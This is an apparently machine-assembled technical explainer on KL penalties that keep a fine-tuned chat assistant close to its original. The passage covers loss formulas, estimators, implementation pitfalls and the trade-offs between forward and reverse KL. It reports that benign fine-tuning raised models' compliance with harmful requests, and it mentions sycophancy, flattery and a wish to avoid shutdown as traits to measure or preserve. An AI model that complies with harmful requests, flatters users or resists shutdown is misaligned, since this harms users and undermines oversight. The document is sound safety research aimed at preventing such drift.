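# KL penalties toward the original assistant during supervised fine-tuning

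## Why fine-tuning changes an assistant, and what the penalty is

A chat assistant is a language model that a developer has trained to answer users' messages in a certain manner. For example, it may be courteous, hold steady positions on contested questions and decline to help with crimes. Fine-tuning trains the model further on a smaller set of examples, usually to make it better at one job, such as solving math problems or drafting a company's support emails. This often changes the assistant's manner as well as its skill at the job.

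A KL penalty is one remedy. The developer keeps a frozen copy of the assistant from before the new training (the original assistant, or reference model) and compares its predictions with those of the model being trained. The penalty is an extra term in the training loss (the number that training reduces), and it grows as the two sets of predictions move apart. KL stands for Kullback–Leibler, and KL divergence measures how much one probability distribution differs from another.

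### Next-token distributions and the fine-tuning loss

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, typically of tens of thousands or more. Given a text, the model computes the probability that each token in the vocabulary comes next. These probabilities form the next-token distribution. To generate an answer, the software draws one token from the distribution, appends it to the text and runs the model again. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed from everything before it.

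Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) starts from a dataset of prompts with given answers. Write $x$ for a prompt, $y_1, y_2, \dots$ for the tokens of its answer, and $p_\theta$ for the probabilities of a model with weights $\theta$. The loss on one example is

$$L_{\text{SFT}} = -\sum_t \log p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1}).$$

The loss at each position is the cross-entropy between the model's distribution and a target that puts probability 1 on the dataset's token and 0 on every other. If the model gives the dataset's token a probability of 0.6, the loss is −ln 0.6, or about 0.51. At a probability of 0.9, the loss is about 0.11. Training adjusts the weights in small steps to make the dataset's answers more probable.

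The loss depends only on the probability of the dataset's token. Suppose that token has probability 0.6, and a courteous alternative and a curt one share the other 0.4. The loss is 0.51 whether the courteous one has 0.3 and the curt one 0.1, or the reverse. Prompts outside the dataset do not affect the loss either. A developer who trains on algebra problems computes no loss on requests for malware, so nothing in the objective favours keeping the assistant's old reply to them.

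Fine-tuning an assistant on algebra can harm how it handles refusals, because the same weights serve both. In *Learning without Forgetting*, Li and Hoiem (2016) gave the standard explanation for image classifiers, which is that fine-tuning degrades performance on old tasks because the shared weights change without any guidance from those tasks. This loss of performance is usually called catastrophic forgetting.

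### What counts as character

For measurement, an assistant's character means its tone, the values and stances it states, and the requests it refuses. Refusals are the easiest to count. A tester sends the same list of harmful requests before and after fine-tuning and compares how many the model answers. To test stances, the tester asks the same question in several wordings, or writes prompts in which the user pushes for one answer, and checks whether the model's position stays the same.

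Tone is harder to measure. In *How LLM Task-Adaptation Reshapes Alignment*, Elcock, Shen and colleagues (2026) assembled one of the broader sets of tests, covering fifteen dimensions that include refusal, truthfulness, consistency of belief, sycophancy (agreeing with a user against the evidence), toxicity and the wish to avoid shutdown. None of these tests directly measures warmth, formality or humour, so a model could keep the same score on all fifteen and still sound like a different assistant.

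Alignment drift is any change in such scores after fine-tuning, whether up or down. Elcock and colleagues found that plain supervised fine-tuning on mathematics or code still causes this drift in small open models from 2024 and 2025.

The best-known early demonstration, *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (Qi, Zeng and colleagues, 2023), concerned refusals. The researchers fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and Meta's Llama-2-7b-Chat on Alpaca, a public collection of ordinary instructions with helpful answers. They made a single pass through the data and used the officially recommended settings for Llama-2. Before and after fine-tuning, they sent each model 330 harmful instructions, thirty for each of eleven categories of use prohibited by Meta's and OpenAI's policies. GPT-4 rated every reply for harmfulness from 1 to 5, and the harmfulness rate was the share of replies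 that got a 5. This rate rose from 5.5% to 31.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3% to 16.1% for Llama-2. With Dolly, another everyday dataset, it rose from 4.5% to 23.9% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.6% to 12.1% for Llama-2.

Both models are now several generations old, so the figures are not a forecast for any current assistant. Each model had the same system prompt (the standing instructions that precede a conversation) before and after training, so a change of prompt cannot explain the rise. Larger learning rates and smaller batches generally made the damage worse. Qi and colleagues suggested that the cause was either forgetting or a built-in tension between being helpful and being harmless, but their data do not separate the two. They also listed "regularized fine-tuning", which includes the KL penalty, among possible remedies, but did not test it.

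### KL divergence

Take two distributions $P$ and $Q$ over the same set of outcomes. The KL divergence from $P$ to $Q$ is

$$\mathrm{KL}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_i P(i)\,\log\frac{P(i)}{Q(i)}.$$

Each outcome has two probabilities, and the KL divergence is the average logarithm of their ratio, with each outcome weighted by its probability under $P$. It is zero when the distributions are identical and positive otherwise.

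A two-outcome case shows how it behaves. Imagine that an assistant has just received a harmful request and that only two first tokens are possible, "I" (as in "I can't help with that") and "Sure". The original assistant gives them 0.9 and 0.1. After fine-tuning, the model gives them 0.5 and 0.5. Then

$$\mathrm{KL}(\text{original} \,\|\, \text{fine-tuned}) = 0.9 \ln\frac{0.9}{0.5} + 0.1 \ln\frac{0.1}{0.5} \approx 0.53 - 0.16 = 0.37.$$

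If fine-tuning had moved the probabilities only to 0.8 and 0.2, the divergence would have been about 0.04. A shift four times as large gives a divergence about ten times as large, so the penalty grows faster than the shift.

Swapping the two models changes the result in the first case from 0.37 to 0.51. Lambert points out in *Regularization*, a chapter of his textbook on learning from human feedback, that KL divergence is not a true distance because the order matters. Practitioners often call it "KL distance" anyway.

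The cross-entropy between a target and a model equals the KL divergence from the target to the model plus the target's entropy (its inherent spread), which training the model cannot change. Ordinary SFT minimises cross-entropy, so it already minimises a KL divergence, with the dataset's answers as the target.

### The penalised loss

The penalty adds the original assistant as another target. Writing $p_0$ for its probabilities, the whole loss is

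$$L = L_{\text{SFT}} + \lambda\, D(p_0, p_\theta),$$

where $D$ is the KL divergence between the two models' next-token distributions, averaged over the positions in some chosen text (the penalty text), and $\lambda$ is the penalty weight. Some developers weight the differences by the original assistant's probabilities, which gives forward KL, and others by the fine-tuned model's, which gives reverse KL.

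With $\lambda = 0$ this is plain SFT. As $\lambda$ grows, the model fits the dataset less closely and stays nearer to the original. At the first training step the two models are identical, so $D$ and its gradient are both zero, and the update is the same as it would be without the penalty. The penalty starts pulling the model back only after it has moved away from the original.

$D$ compares the original and fine-tuned assistants' probabilities on the penalty text, and does not measure refusal, honesty or tone. It protects a habit only to the extent that a change in the habit would change those probabilities, or that the shared weights extend the protection to other text. It also doesn't distinguish good habits from bad ones, so if the original assistant flattered its users, a strong penalty will tend to keep the flattery.

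### Where the idea came from

KL penalties toward an original model predate chat assistants. In *KL-Divergence Regularized Deep Neural Network Adaptation For Improved Large Vocabulary Speech Recognition*, Yu, Yao and colleagues (2013) adapted a very large speech recognition network using very little data. They added a KL term that kept the adapted network's probabilities over small units of speech sound close to those of the unadapted network.

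Li and Hoiem reached a similar loss from distillation, which trains one network to reproduce another's output probabilities. Other researchers had used distillation to compress large networks into small ones, but Li and Hoiem used it to keep a network close to its original version. Before training an image classifier on a new task, they ran the original network on every new image and recorded its probabilities for the old tasks' labels. They then trained on the new task's loss plus a weighted distillation loss that penalized departures from the recorded probabilities. The distillation loss did only slightly better than other reasonable measures of similarity.

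Li and Hoiem used no images from the old tasks. They acknowledged that the new images might represent the old domain poorly, but performance on the old tasks held up well. Another group, using a nearly identical method called A-LTM, concluded that developers have to keep the old data. Li and Hoiem attributed the disagreement mainly to the choice of tasks. They had started from a network trained on a large dataset and added smaller tasks, while the A-LTM experiments went from small to large. Fine-tuning a chat assistant looks more like Li and Hoiem's setup, which is mildly encouraging, though labeling images is very different from refusing requests.

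The closest precursor of the penalty on language models comes from machine translation. In *Regularized Training Objective for Continued Training for Domain Adaptation*, Khayrallah, Thompson and colleagues (2018) took a general translation model and trained it further on a specialised domain, such as descriptions of medicines. Their loss combined the usual cross-entropy on the reference translation with the cross-entropy between the frozen general model's word distribution and that of the model being trained. The second term has the same gradient as a forward KL penalty because the frozen model's entropy is constant. They weighted the two terms $1-\alpha$ and $\alpha$, so $\alpha = 0.1$ corresponds to $\lambda \approx 0.11$ in the formula above.

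Their German-to-English results already show a trade-off similar to the later one. On general news, the original model scored 33.8 BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations. Further training on medical text cut this to 23.6 without the extra term and to 27.0 with $\alpha = 0.1$, so the term recovered about a third of the loss. It lowered the medical score only slightly, from 48.5 to 48.1. A weaker setting, $\alpha = 0.01$, raised the medical score to 49.3 but recovered almost none of the loss on news (24.1).

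The KL penalty also has a separate origin in reinforcement learning, where a model produces an output, receives a score (the reward), and changes so as to score higher. A model trained on an imperfect score can forget how to produce sensible output. To prevent this, Jaques, Gu and colleagues (2016), in *Sequence Tutor*, kept a fixed copy of their pre-trained network and reduced the reward by the model's KL divergence from that copy, a technique from control theory known as KL control. Lambert credits this work with the first such penalty on dialogue agents, but its experiments were on melodies and molecules. Three years later, Jaques, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2019), in *Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog*, applied the penalty to dialogue. They trained chat models on recorded conversations, rewarding signs such as a user's positive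 sentiment or a longer chat, and penalised divergence from the pre-trained model.

In the same year Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, brought the term into what became reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compared pieces of text from GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. A second model learned from these comparisons to predict which text people would prefer, and GPT-2 then trained against the predictions. For an answer $y$ to a prompt $x$, the reward was

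$$R(x,y) = r(x,y) - \lambda \log\frac{p_\theta(y \mid x)}{p_0(y \mid x)},$$

with $r$ the predicted preference. Averaged over answers that the model itself generates, the logarithm is exactly the reverse KL divergence from the frozen copy. Ziegler and colleagues wanted it partly to keep the model within the range of text where the predicted preferences were still valid, and partly to keep the writing coherent and on topic.

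The KL penalty became standard in RLHF, and Lambert describes it as the most popular form of regularisation there as of 2026. It is less established in newer kinds of reinforcement learning. Lambert's lecture slides, *Regularization in RL, Why RL Generalizes, and Why SFT Forgets*, list recent training recipes for tool-using models that omit it, including those of GLM-5 and Kimi.

### Dataset text and the model's own text

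The penalty's formula is much the same in SFT as in RLHF, but the text it is computed on comes from a different source. In RLHF, the developer computes the penalty on answers the model generates. If the model starts producing abusive answers to the training prompts, the penalty rises because the frozen copy gives those answers a low probability.

In SFT, the dataset fixes the prompts and answers before training begins. When the developer measures the penalty on that same dataset, it compares the fine-tuned model with the original only on text that the fine-tuned model didn't write. A mathematics dataset contains no harmful requests, so the fine-tuned model could start to comply with them while its next-token distributions on worked solutions stayed close to the original's.

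The penalty also conflicts more directly with the training objective in SFT than in training on a reward. Many answers may earn a high reward, and the model can learn to give those that the original assistant was already fairly likely to give. The SFT loss pushes up the probability of one specific token at each position, and where the original assistant gave that token a low probability, the penalty pushes it back down.

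Lambert's chapter reports an experiment in which Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal trained models on new tasks by reinforcement learning and by SFT. Reinforcement learning reached the same performance on the new task with less KL divergence from the starting model and less loss of earlier skills. Across their runs, the divergence on the new task's data closely predicted the forgetting ($R^2 = 0.96$), and the source of the training text accounted for the whole difference between the methods. They measured forgetting by performance on earlier tasks, so whether refusals and stances follow the same curve would have to be tested separately. The correlation also does not establish that reducing the divergence will prevent forgetting, which would have to be tested by training with the penalty and measuring the forgetting.

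## How the penalised loss is computed

### One training step

At each step, the software feeds a small batch of dataset examples to both the model being trained and the original assistant. In one pass, each model predicts every token of the dataset's answer from the dataset tokens before it. Neither model generates any text, because the answer is already in the input.

A prediction leaves the model as a list of logits, one unbounded score for each token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total. With both sets of logits in hand, the software does the following:

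1. At each position, it computes the trainable model's cross-entropy on the dataset's token.
2. At each position, it computes the KL divergence between the two models' distributions, summing over the whole vocabulary.
3. It discards (masks) the predictions of prompt tokens, because the developer wants to train the answers and not the users' questions.
4. It averages each quantity over the remaining positions, multiplies the average KL by $\lambda$ and adds the average cross-entropy.
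5. It computes the gradient of this total and updates the trainable model. The original's probabilities enter as constants, and its weights stay as they were.

*In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues, 2026) uses this form of loss, computed from the logits of both models on the ordinary training text. Elcock and colleagues also compare the full distributions at each position, in the reverse direction.

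The mask is easy to get wrong because the model predicts the answer's first token at the position of the last prompt token. A mask that removes every prompt position therefore also removes the comparison for that first token, where a refusal starting with "I can't" already differs from a compliant answer starting with "Sure".

### One position in numbers

Suppose the vocabulary has only three tokens and the model is about to answer an algebra question. The original assistant tends to open with "Happy" (as in "Happy to help"). The dataset's answer opens with "First", and some training has already made the model more likely to open that way.

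| Token | Original: logit | Original: probability | Fine-tuned: logit | Fine-tuned: probability | Term in forward KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Happy | 1.61 | 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.2 | 0.5 ln(0.5/0.2) = 0.458 |
| First | 1.39 | 0.4 | 1.95 | 0.7 | 0.4 ln(0.4/0.7) = −0.224 |
| Obviously | 0 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 | 0 |

The terms add up to a forward KL of 0.234 (the reverse KL is 0.209). The cross-entropy is −ln 0.7, or 0.357. With $\lambda = 0.1$, this position contributes 0.357 + 0.1 × 0.234 = 0.380 to the loss before averaging.

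If training had left "First" at 0.7 but moved the rest to 0.1 for "Happy" and 0.2 for "Obviously", the cross-entropy would still be 0.357. The forward KL would be 0.51, more than twice its previous value, because the model would give less probability to the courteous "Happy" and more to the condescending "Obviously" than the original does. The KL sums over the whole vocabulary, so it measures this change in tone even though the dataset never uses either token.

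### Estimates from a single token

Many implementations skip this sum and use only the two models' probabilities for the token that occurs in the text. The practice comes from reinforcement learning, where the model has just generated the text. Lambert's slides for the RLHF Book's *Lecture 10* include a few lines of code that sample an answer from the model, score its tokens under both models, and add up the differences in log-probability.

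Schulman (2020), in *Approximating KL Divergence*, compared three such estimators. Let $y$ be a token that the fine-tuned model has sampled, and let $r = p_0(y)/p_\theta(y)$. The simplest estimator, $k_1 = -\log r$, has the right average, which is the reverse KL. It is also very noisy, since it comes out negative on many samples although a KL divergence cannot be negative. The second, $k_2 = \tfrac{1}{2}(\log r)^2$, is never negative but has a bias that grows with the divergence. The third is

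$$k_3 = r - 1 - \log r,$$

which is never negative and has the right average. Schulman tested them on two normal distributions with a true KL of 0.005. The standard deviation of $k_1$ was 20 times the true value, and that of $k_3$ was 1.42 times. At a true KL of 0.5 the advantage was much smaller, 2 against 1.7.

The estimator $k_3$ works because the added term, $r - 1$, averages to zero when $y$ is sampled from the fine-tuned model $p_\theta$. The average of $r$ is then $\sum_y p_\theta(y)\,p_0(y)/p_\theta(y) = \sum_y p_0(y) = 1$. In SFT, $y$ comes from the dataset instead, so the added term may not average to zero.

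In the three-token example, $k_3$ is 0.584 for "Happy", 0.131 for "First" and 0 for "Obviously". Weighted by the fine-tuned model's probabilities, these average to 0.209, the reverse KL. But the dataset's answer always opens with "First", so the estimate is always 0.131, which is neither KL. More data would not correct it. It would not help either if the original assistant had written the dataset, since the average would then be 0.344, against a forward KL of 0.234. (Samples from the original do give the forward KL if the developer also turns the ratio $r$ upside down.)

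PyTorch's documentation for the function *k3_kl_token_estimate* includes the same warning that, on tokens from any other source, the result is still a nonnegative measure of difference but does not estimate either KL divergence. It also lists PyTorch's own SFT loss as one of the uses of this approximation.

In *Palmyra x6 Technical Report*, Du, Kamble and colleagues (2026) describe a tool-using production model that the company Writer built by fine-tuning GLM-5.2, an open model with 744 billion parameters. They also apply $k_3$ to the dataset's tokens, with $\lambda = 0.1$, and state that they do not average over the model's own samples. They call the penalty forward KL, but with their ratio, $p_0/p_\theta$, the estimator would give reverse KL if the tokens were sampled from the model being trained.

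The difference matters for more than labelling. A penalty on one token's probability is blind to how the model divides the remaining probability, so it would miss the shift from "Happy" to "Obviously" at this position. It also resists the dataset only weakly. The derivative of $k_3$ with respect to $\log p_\theta(y)$ is $1 - r$, and that of the cross-entropy is −1. Together they give

$$-1 + \lambda(1 - r),$$

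which is negative for any $\lambda$ below 1. At a single position, then, the penalty with $\lambda = 0.1$ weakens the push toward the dataset's token by at most a tenth and never stops it. With the full-vocabulary forward KL and the same $\lambda$, the two forces in the example balance once "First" reaches a probability of about 0.95. Du and colleagues' loss is a little different, because they multiply each token's cross-entropy by the token's current probability. Their penalty can outweigh it, but only on tokens whose probability is below 0.1.

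An unbiased estimate of the KL can still have a biased gradient, even on text that the model has just sampled. *A Comedy of Estimators* (2025), a study of KL terms in reinforcement learning, shows that $k_3$ placed directly in the loss gives a biased gradient for reverse KL. The gradient of $k_3$ is $1 - r$ times the gradient of $\log p_\theta(y)$, and its average over the model's own tokens is the gradient of forward KL at that position. None of the configurations in the study gives an unbiased gradient when the samples come from a different model than the one being trained.

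Summing over the vocabulary removes the problem at each position, but the earlier tokens still come from the dataset. Several papers, including Goel, Maji and Mazumder's *Learning to Stay Safe* (2026), write the penalty as a KL between distributions over whole answers. That KL equals the sum of the per-position divergences, averaged over answers sampled from the model that comes first in the KL. There are too many possible answers to enumerate, so researchers must estimate it by sampling. *Better Estimation of the Kullback–Leibler Divergence Between Language Models* (2025) applies Rao–Blackwellization to each step of the sampled estimate, replacing the single-token term with its exact average over the vocabulary, given the tokens so far. The SFT penalty computes the same sum along dataset answers, so it is exact for the prefixes in those answers but is not an estimate of the divergence between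 the two models' answers in general.

### Averages and sums

The same $\lambda$ can give penalties of very different sizes in two codebases, depending on whether they average or sum the KL over tokens. Suppose an answer has 300 tokens, an average cross-entropy of 0.5 and an average KL of 0.02, and $\lambda$ is 0.1. If the software averages both quantities, the penalty is 0.002, which is tiny compared with the cross-entropy. If it averages the cross-entropy but sums the KL, the penalty is 300 times larger, at 0.6, and exceeds the cross-entropy. Summing the KL also penalises long answers more than short ones with the same average KL.

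Published formulas do not always show which convention applies. *Self-Distillation for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026), which uses the penalty as a baseline, explicitly divides the KL by the number of tokens. Elcock and colleagues write the cross-entropy as a sum over tokens but the KL without a position index, so their formula alone does not determine the relative weight of the two terms.

PyTorch's *Source code for torchrl.objectives.llm.sft* can have the opposite mismatch. It always averages the KL, and by default it also divides the cross-entropy by the answer's length. If a user turns off that division, the cross-entropy of a 300-token answer becomes 300 times larger, which makes the penalty 300 times weaker in comparison.

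Two smaller discrepancies remain under the default. First, the code averages the cross-entropy within each answer and then across answers, so a short answer counts as much as a long one, but it pools the KL over all tokens in the batch, which gives long answers more influence. Second, it sets the log-probabilities of prompt tokens to zero but still counts those positions when it averages the KL. With a 900-token prompt and a 100-token answer, the penalty is a tenth of the average over answer tokens. A developer who copies $\lambda$ from a paper should first check what each term is divided by.

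### Compute and memory

The penalty needs an extra forward pass, in which the original assistant processes the text and produces its logits. It needs no extra backward pass (the computation of gradients), because the original assistant does not change. In *The Effectiveness of Approximate Regularized Replay for Efficient Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Riemer, Miehling and colleagues (2025) estimate that full fine-tuning takes 1.5 times as much compute with the penalty as without it. They assume that a backward pass takes as much compute as a forward pass, so a step goes from two units of compute to three. A more common rule of thumb is that a backward pass takes twice as much compute as a forward pass, in which case a step goes from three units to four.

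The original model must also be held in memory. Its weights take up as much space as those of the model in training, or about 16 GB for 8 billion parameters at two bytes each. Total training memory less than doubles, because the frozen copy needs neither gradients nor the running averages that the optimiser keeps for every trainable weight. Du and colleagues trained Palmyra x6 with a separate frozen copy, whose weights take up about 1.5 terabytes.

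A LoRA adapter removes the need for a second copy of the model. The base weights stay frozen, and the adapter adds a small correction to them. In Riemer and colleagues' experiments, the adapter was always less than 0.5% of the model's size. The software runs the model once with the adapter on to get the fine-tuned distribution, and once with it off to get the original's. This stops working if a developer merges the adapter into the base weights, because the software can no longer switch it off.

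The saving is mostly in memory rather than computation. The two forward passes give different intermediate results from the first adapted layer onward, so they can share almost nothing after it. Training an adapter still requires carrying gradients back through the frozen layers, which takes about as much computation as a forward pass. A second forward pass therefore adds roughly half to the computation in each step, which is modest for a small fine-tuning job but noticeable for a company that runs thousands of them. Kaczér and colleagues nevertheless call the penalty's overhead negligible, and Riemer and colleagues also expect little extra computation with LoRA.

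The developer can avoid the repeated pass by storing the original's outputs, since neither the dataset nor the original changes during training. PyTorch's SFT loss reads log-probabilities stored this way. A single-token penalty requires one stored number per token, while the full-vocabulary sum requires one for every vocabulary entry at each token. With 150,000 entries at two bytes each, 300 answers of 500 tokens would fill about 45 GB.

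The size of the logits is a problem even when they are not stored, because both models' logits must be in memory during the step. For one text of 2,000 tokens and a vocabulary of 150,000, one set of logits at four bytes each takes 1.2 GB, and computing the KL creates several arrays of that size. When Elcock and colleagues added the full-vocabulary penalty, they had to cut the micro-batch (the number of examples each GPU processes at once) from four to one. They still used 64 examples for each weight update, so batch size does not confound their comparison with plain SFT.

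Storing full logits takes far more memory when texts are long. Du and colleagues trained on sequences of up to 65,536 tokens with a vocabulary of 154,880, and one full set of logits at that length would take about 20 GB at two bytes each. Saving memory would be a good reason to use their single-token penalty, although they do not give it as their reason.

Some of this memory use is avoidable. Hugging Face's *SFT Trainer* computes the ordinary cross-entropy in chunks by default, so it never has to hold all the logits in memory at once. The KL is also a sum over positions, so a developer could compute it in chunks too.

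### The penalty as a prior, and its effect on the weights

Riemer and colleagues give the penalty a Bayesian interpretation. The prior measures how plausible each setting of the weights is before any data arrive, and the likelihood measures how well each setting predicts the data. The most probable setting given the data maximises the log-likelihood plus the log-prior. The log-likelihood is the negative cross-entropy. If the prior is proportional to $\exp(-\lambda D)$, the log-prior is the negative KL penalty, up to a constant. Minimising the penalised loss then means finding the most probable weights under a prior in which the original assistant is the most probable model and others become exponentially less probable as their predictions diverge from its own.

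When the loss uses averages, the penalty resembles a prior only loosely. Multiplying the averaged loss by the number of answer tokens, $N$, turns the cross-entropy into the full negative log-likelihood and the penalty into $\lambda N D$, so the prior gets stronger in proportion to the data. An ordinary prior loses influence as data accumulates, but here doubling the dataset at a fixed $\lambda$ leaves the balance between cross-entropy and penalty unchanged.

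For small changes in the weights, $D$ has a simple form. Because $D$ and its gradient are both zero at the original weights, the leading term is quadratic:

$$\mathrm{KL} \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,\Delta\theta^{\top} F\, \Delta\theta.$$

Here $\Delta\theta$ is the change in the weights and $F$ is the Fisher information matrix, which measures how sensitive the model's log-probabilities are to each combination of weight changes. Schulman gives the general expansion, whose leading term is the same for forward and reverse KL, so the direction of the KL hardly matters while the model is still close to the original.

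Riemer and colleagues omit the ½ when they introduce this approximation. Their next line, a log-prior of $-\tfrac{\lambda}{2}\Delta\theta^{\top}F\Delta\theta$, is correct and follows from the version with the ½. They then give the covariance of the matching Gaussian prior as $\tfrac{1}{2}F^{-1}$ instead of $\tfrac{1}{\lambda}F^{-1}$. A case with two possible tokens confirms the ½. If the original assistant gives "I" a probability of 0.9 and a small change lowers it to 0.89, the exact forward KL is 0.00052. The Fisher information for a probability $p$ is $1/(p(1-p))$, or 11.1 here, so the approximation gives ½ × 11.1 × 0.01² = 0.00056. Without the ½, the result would be twice as large. The slip does not affect their experiments, which use the KL itself.

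The quadratic form shows that the penalty on a weight change depends on how much the change alters predictions on the penalty text, so a tiny change can be penalised heavily and a large one not at all. A penalty on the weights themselves, such as the squared distance from their original values, needs no second forward pass, but it penalises all changes of a given size equally, whether or not they affect any prediction.

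*Proximal Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) adapts clipping from reinforcement learning as another alternative to adding a penalty to the loss. The method tracks the ratio of the current model's probability for a dataset token to the probability under an earlier version of the model. Once the ratio rises past a set limit, that token stops contributing to the update. The earlier version is the model before its latest updates and need not be the original assistant, so clipping mainly limits how fast the model changes, unlike a KL penalty, which limits its total distance from where it began.

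## Forward and reverse KL

Forward and reverse KL hardly differ for small changes, but they differ substantially when some token becomes many times more or less probable. This happens when an assistant starts complying with a request it used to refuse, so the choice between them may matter most for the habits a developer most wants to keep.

### The pull on each token

From here on, $p$ is the fine-tuned model's next-token distribution at one position, and $r$ is the original model's. (In the previous section, $r$ was a ratio of probabilities.) Training changes $p$ by changing the logits $z$, so the gradient of the penalty with respect to each token's logit shows how strongly the penalty pushes that logit up or down.

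The softmax function gives $\partial \log p_j / \partial z_i = \mathbf{1}[i=j] - p_i$, where $\mathbf{1}[i=j]$ is 1 if $i$ and $j$ are the same token and 0 otherwise. In forward KL only the term $-\sum_j r_j \log p_j$ depends on the logits, so

$$\frac{\partial}{\partial z_i}\,\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(r\,\|\,p) = -\lambda\sum_j r_j\,(\mathbf{1}[i=j]-p_i) = \lambda\,(p_i - r_i).$$

In reverse KL, $p$ appears both as the weight and inside the logarithm. Since $\partial p_j/\partial z_i = p_j(\mathbf{1}[i=j]-p_i)$,

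$$\frac{\partial}{\partial z_i}\,\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,r) = \lambda\sum_j p_j\,(\mathbf{1}[i=j]-p_i)\left(\log\frac{p_j}{r_j}+1\right) = \lambda\,p_i\left(\log\frac{p_i}{r_i}-\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,r)\right).$$

Under gradient descent, forward KL pushes each token's logit up or down by the difference between the token's probabilities under the original and fine-tuned models. With reverse KL, the size of the push is the difference between the token's log-ratio and the average log-ratio, multiplied by the token's probability under the fine-tuned model, so the push is very weak for any token that model has almost stopped using.

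For the harmful request from the first section, the original assistant opens with "I" (a refusal) with probability 0.9 and with "Sure" with probability 0.1. The table gives the upward push on the logit of "I" as fine-tuning lowers the probability of "I", with $\lambda = 1$.

| Fine-tuned probability of "I" | Push from forward KL | Push from reverse KL |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| 0.1 | 0.80 | 0.40 |
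| 0.01 | 0.89 | 0.067 |
| 0.001 | 0.90 | 0.009 |

At 0.5, reverse KL is stronger than forward KL. At 0.001, it is about a hundred times weaker, and forward KL is close to its maximum strength.

At that point, the reverse KL penalty is 2.29, just under the limit of −ln 0.1 = 2.30 that it approaches as the probability of "I" goes to zero. The penalty is nearly flat there, so small changes to the logits hardly reduce it. Forward KL is 5.89 and has no upper limit. A developer who monitors reverse KL during training could therefore see a high value that the penalty does little to lower.

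A penalty applied from the first step counteracts the fall in a refusal's probability throughout training, so the probability may not fall this far, though it can if $\lambda$ is small. This weakness matters more when a developer adds the penalty late, to repair an assistant that has already stopped refusing.

### Where the dataset and the penalty balance

Now suppose the dataset has the token $y$ at this position. The cross-entropy has gradient $p_i - \mathbf{1}[i=y]$. Adding the forward-KL gradient and setting the sum to zero gives

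$$p_i = \frac{\mathbf{1}[i=y]+\lambda r_i}{1+\lambda}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad p(y)=\frac{1+\lambda r(y)}{1+\lambda}.$$

Training on softened labels has the same solution. The softened label puts probability $1/(1+\lambda)$ on the dataset's token and distributes the remaining $\lambda/(1+\lambda)$ over the vocabulary in proportion to the original assistant's probabilities. Ordinary label smoothing distributes the remainder evenly, so implausible tokens get as much of it as plausible ones. When *Self-Distillation for Supervised Fine-Tuning* tried ordinary label smoothing on a small Qwen model learning to call software tools, accuracy rose by at most three points, and some settings did worse than plain SFT.

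Reverse KL takes one more step. For any fixed value of $p(y)$, the penalty is smallest when the other tokens share the rest in their original proportions. The loss then depends on $p(y)$ alone:

$$-\log p(y)+\lambda\left[p(y)\log\frac{p(y)}{r(y)}+(1-p(y))\log\frac{1-p(y)}{1-r(y)}\right].$$

Its derivative is zero when

$$\operatorname{logit} p(y)-\operatorname{logit} r(y)=\frac{1}{\lambda\,p(y)},$$

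where logit $q$ means $\log\frac{q}{1-q}$, the log-odds of a probability. This has no closed solution, but there is only one, and trial and error finds it quickly.

With either KL direction, the tokens other than $y$ keep their original proportions at the optimum. Plain SFT doesn't preserve these proportions, because cross-entropy lowers each alternative's logit in proportion to its probability, so the logits of the most likely alternatives fall most. *Self-Distillation for Supervised Fine-Tuning* measures this at the less predictable positions in the tool-use data. On average, the original model gave the dataset's token a probability of 0.10 and its own top five alternatives a combined 0.88. After SFT, the dataset's token had 0.94 and those alternatives 0.05. The ranking also changed, and the overlap between the old and new top fives (tokens in both lists divided by tokens in either) was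 only 0.14.

The two directions disagree about how far to let $y$ rise. Here are the optima for a token to which the original gave a probability of 0.01:

| $\lambda$ | $p(y)$ with forward KL | $p(y)$ with reverse KL |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.95 | above 0.999 |
| 0.1 | 0.91 | 0.996 |
| 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.45 |
| 1 | 0.51 | 0.28 |

Forward KL is stricter at $\lambda = 0.1$, and reverse KL is stricter at $\lambda = 1$. For this token, the two optima cross at $\lambda$ of about 0.19. The crossing point is lower for tokens the original assistant found less likely. It is near 0.43 if the original gave the token a probability of 0.1, and near 0.09 if it gave 0.0001.

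This happens because reverse KL can reach at most −ln 0.01, or 4.6, when all the probability moves to $y$, while forward KL grows without limit as the probabilities of the alternatives approach zero. Multiplied by 0.1, reverse KL is too small to prevent that shift, whereas forward KL always keeps some probability on the alternatives. With a larger weight, reverse KL's heavy penalty for putting probability on a token that the original hardly ever used starts to dominate.

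This affects refusals that the dataset directly trains against. Suppose the dataset answers a harmful request with "Sure", to which the original assistant gave probability 0.01, while it gave the refusal opening "I" 0.9. With $\lambda = 0.5$, training with forward KL gives "Sure" 0.67 and "I" 0.30 at the optimum. Reverse KL gives them 0.45 and 0.50, so the refusal remains the likelier opening. Forward KL with any $\lambda$ below 1 leaves the dataset's token above one half, so software that picks the most probable token at each step would comply every time. At $\lambda = 0.1$, however, forward KL leaves "I" with about 8%, while reverse KL leaves it with less than half a percent.

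### Limits of the one-position analysis

A real model produces the logits at every position from the same weights, so a training step that restores one refusal may help or harm another. A refusal opening that gets almost no gradient from reverse KL at its own position could still recover because the penalty also acts on similar positions where refusing is still more likely.

AdamW, the optimiser Elcock and colleagues used, divides each weight's update by a running measure of how large its recent gradients have been, so a hundredfold difference between gradients on a logit may not produce a hundredfold difference in how far the weights move.

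Datasets also rarely have a single right token at a given position. If answers to similar prompts open in several ways, the dataset's target is effectively a distribution $d$, and the forward optimum becomes $(d+\lambda r)/(1+\lambda)$. Training usually stops after a few passes through the data, before reaching any of these optima. Codebases also average the two terms differently, so the crossing point of 0.19 isn't a setting to copy.

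### Mode-covering and mode-seeking

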